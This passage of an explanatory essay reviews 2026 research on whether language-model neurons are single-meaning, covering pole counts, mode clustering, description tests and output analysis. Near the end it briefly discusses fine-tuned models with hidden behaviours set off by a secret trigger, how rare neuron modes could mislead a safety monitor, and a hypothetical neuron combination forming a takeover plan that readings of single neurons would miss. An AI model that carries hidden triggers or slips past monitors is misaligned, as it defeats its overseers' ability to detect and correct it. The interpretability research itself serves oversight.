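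Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His objection is serious because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. River banks lead to fish, fish to chips, and chips to computers, but a neuron that fired on both river banks and computers would still be a poor example of a single job. A chain found afterwards is therefore weak evidence, and a record of the neuron during training is much better, because recursive generalisation predicts that the triggers appear in order, each close to an earlier one, and arbitrary mixing does not. Cammarata reports this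 pattern wherever he has watched neurons develop. Another useful test would be to show judges pairs of triggers without their sources and see whether they can tell which pairs come from one neuron and which from two.

### Counting neurons with one main job

Three estimates show how much the numbers have changed since 2023:

| Model | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | 2023 | About 1.7% of neurons are interpretable |
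| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

The middle estimate comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the other two come from Cammarata's essay. thezvi warns against reading them as a direct rise from 1.7 to 90 percent. The first and last rows differ in the model, the tools and the criterion. The two GPT-2 XL estimates are for the same model, so the rise between them must come from better tools and a different criterion.

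The last row also counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is the positive or negative side of a gated neuron's activation. A neuron that is positive for one subject and negative for another would count as two clean poles, each with a single function. If 90 percent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81 percent of neurons. Counting poles separately is reasonable, because the neuron adds opposite vectors in the two cases, but it makes the total look better than counting whole neurons would.

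Counting weak activations also changes the figures. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In his experience, including weak activations mostly increases the number of related topics per neuron. When he considered only strong activations in the sets he examined most closely, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small.

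Some apparent extra functions of neurons were errors of the tool. In many of the passages that seemed to be unrelated triggers for the Titanic neuron, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text, and researchers could easily have classified the neuron as kind (a). SAE latents that fire before "hair" and promote "hair" could be misclassified in the same way.

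Cammarata has responded to complaints about the 90 percent figure by saying he doesn't think much depends on it. He included a rough number because early readers wanted one, and he thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. That is a fair defense of the figure, but the essay's claim that networks are already clean still needs some standard for what counts as clean. Other researchers still assume the opposite. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread and uses several AI agents to explain neurons that respond to distinct concepts.

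### Do only the strong activations matter?

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

To test whether weak activations could be ignored, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. They found that neurons have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

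These figures depend partly on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that the test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose and left a shared, always-on expert untouched. The post repeats the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, where every neuron is available on every token, the smallest model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent. The share also fell with size in the other three families of this type. But the number of neurons kept rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

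Explaining a prediction takes more work when there are more neurons per token, but this doesn't show that each neuron has more roles, just as a higher L0 doesn't show that SAE latents are more mixed. The post's measurements therefore cast doubt on the idea that large models are easy to read, but they are not evidence of kind (a), (b) or (c).

### Grouping a neuron's activity into modes

To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues set aside the question of whether its triggers look alike. They argue that the answer depends on what a person regards as one concept, and that inputs which seem unrelated may share a function. Their method compares the computations in which the neuron takes part. In outline, it has three steps:

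1. For each passage, trace which earlier neurons drove the neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. This is the neuron's subcircuit in that passage.
2. Cluster the subcircuits, so that passages in which the neuron interacts with similar components fall into the same group.
3. Treat each group as a mode, and describe the function that the neuron has in it.

The hypothetical neuron from the first section, which is used to close brackets in code and to choose between "is" and "are" in prose, should have two modes, because different neurons would drive it in the two cases and different neurons would use its output. A neuron that carries out addition in both sums and month calculations might have only one mode, if later neurons use its output in the same way for both.

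Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far greater causal effects than the rest. The other neurons had only a few important modes, which the researchers could usually describe.

This is the most direct evidence so far against widespread mixing of kind (c), in which a unit's role changes with context. Listing the passages that activate a neuron could not have provided it, because similar text may precede two different uses of the same output. The method can still find neurons with unrelated roles. One has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

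Their summary weights modes by causal importance, so a rare mode has little effect on it even if it is very different from the main one. This is sensible for understanding typical behaviour, but anyone building a safety monitor would need to know about the tornado mode, because it could set off an alarm meant for Colorado.

### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a short description of it. They then tested whether the description was good enough to use without looking at the neuron again.

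| Test | What a judge model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Estimates the activation at each token where the neuron is strongly active | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablation |
| Input synthesis | Writes new text to activate the neuron | Produces stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

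Detection is the easiest of the three. A description that mentions only Colorado would separate most passages that activate the Colorado neuron from random text, and the rare tornado passages would hardly lower its accuracy. Heap and colleagues give another reason for caution, since they found that latents from random networks, which had learned nothing, often had accurate descriptions too.

The simulation test is harder to pass in that way because it measures an effect on the model's predictions. The researchers ablate the neuron, substitute the simulated activations, and check how much of the lost performance returns. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and replacement could undo at most 0.008 of that increase, a score of 73 percent would mean that the simulation undid about 0.006. The score covers strong activations, so it doesn't show how well a description would account for weak ones.

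Input synthesis shows that the agents understood at least one trigger very well. A neuron with two unrelated triggers could still pass, since text for either one would be enough. Together, the tests are good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but weaker evidence that they are complete.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output when it fires, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, which interprets a vector by its average effect on later output tokens.

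Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not include the name.

The neuron's sign is easy to get wrong. In this model's gated MLPs, the activation is the product of two readings of the stream:

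a = SiLU(g · h′) × (r · h′)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first reading acts as a gate. With readings of 2 and −1.5, the activation is about 1.76 × (−1.5), or −2.6. In the "John" neuron, the gate is open only when the second reading is negative. The neuron therefore adds positive multiples of −w, which promote "John". A researcher who listed only the tokens that w promotes would miss "John", because it is near the bottom of that ranking.

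This neuron still fits kind (a) by its inputs, because passwords and Gospels are unrelated. It isn't a convincing case of kind (b), in which the trigger and effect need different descriptions, because "the next word is John" describes both. It also isn't kind (c), because its contribution is the same each time.

A more serious form of mixing would occur if w itself represented two unrelated concepts. If w pointed halfway between the directions for "John" and "fraction", the neuron would promote both words whenever it added w. Superposition could easily produce such vectors when unrelated features share a neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that mixed outputs are rare, but it doesn't address the variety of triggers in kind (a).

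The J-lens finds only single-token concepts, so a vector that carries "John" and something harder to name might appear to carry only "John". The entropy neurons near the end of GPT-2 change the model's confidence, which shows that a neuron's most important effect may not correspond to a word.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, although tuned lens results had suggested that directions change meaning from layer to layer. If later layers read a neuron's vector in much the same way wherever it enters the stream, one possible source of kind (c) becomes less likely. The test does not show that they read it the same way in every context. The final layers also need a separate check, because the J-lens readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn sharply towards the next token only in the last 8 percent of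 its depth.

The researchers also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when a fact is stored across many of them.

### Using neurons without a complete explanation

The output view also has practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by both their triggers and their outputs, with no training and no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. One would expect this difference between detection and steering if outputs are cleaner than triggers,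 but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

They also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in several models. The fine-tuned models had learned hidden behaviours, such as acting differently when a secret trigger appears. Fine-tuning had reused the neurons' existing functions, so a neuron can take part in a new behaviour without gaining a new function. This is evidence against fine-tuning being a major source of kind (c), at least in these models.

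According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. Better estimates of typical neurons would not remove this worry. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct descriptions of the individual neurons would not reveal the plan.

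Modes partly address this, since they record which other neurons a neuron works with. But researchers can find only the modes that occur in the text they examine, and average loss is a poor guide to what they have missed. If removing weak activations raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million and nowhere else, the average would rise by only 0.00001.
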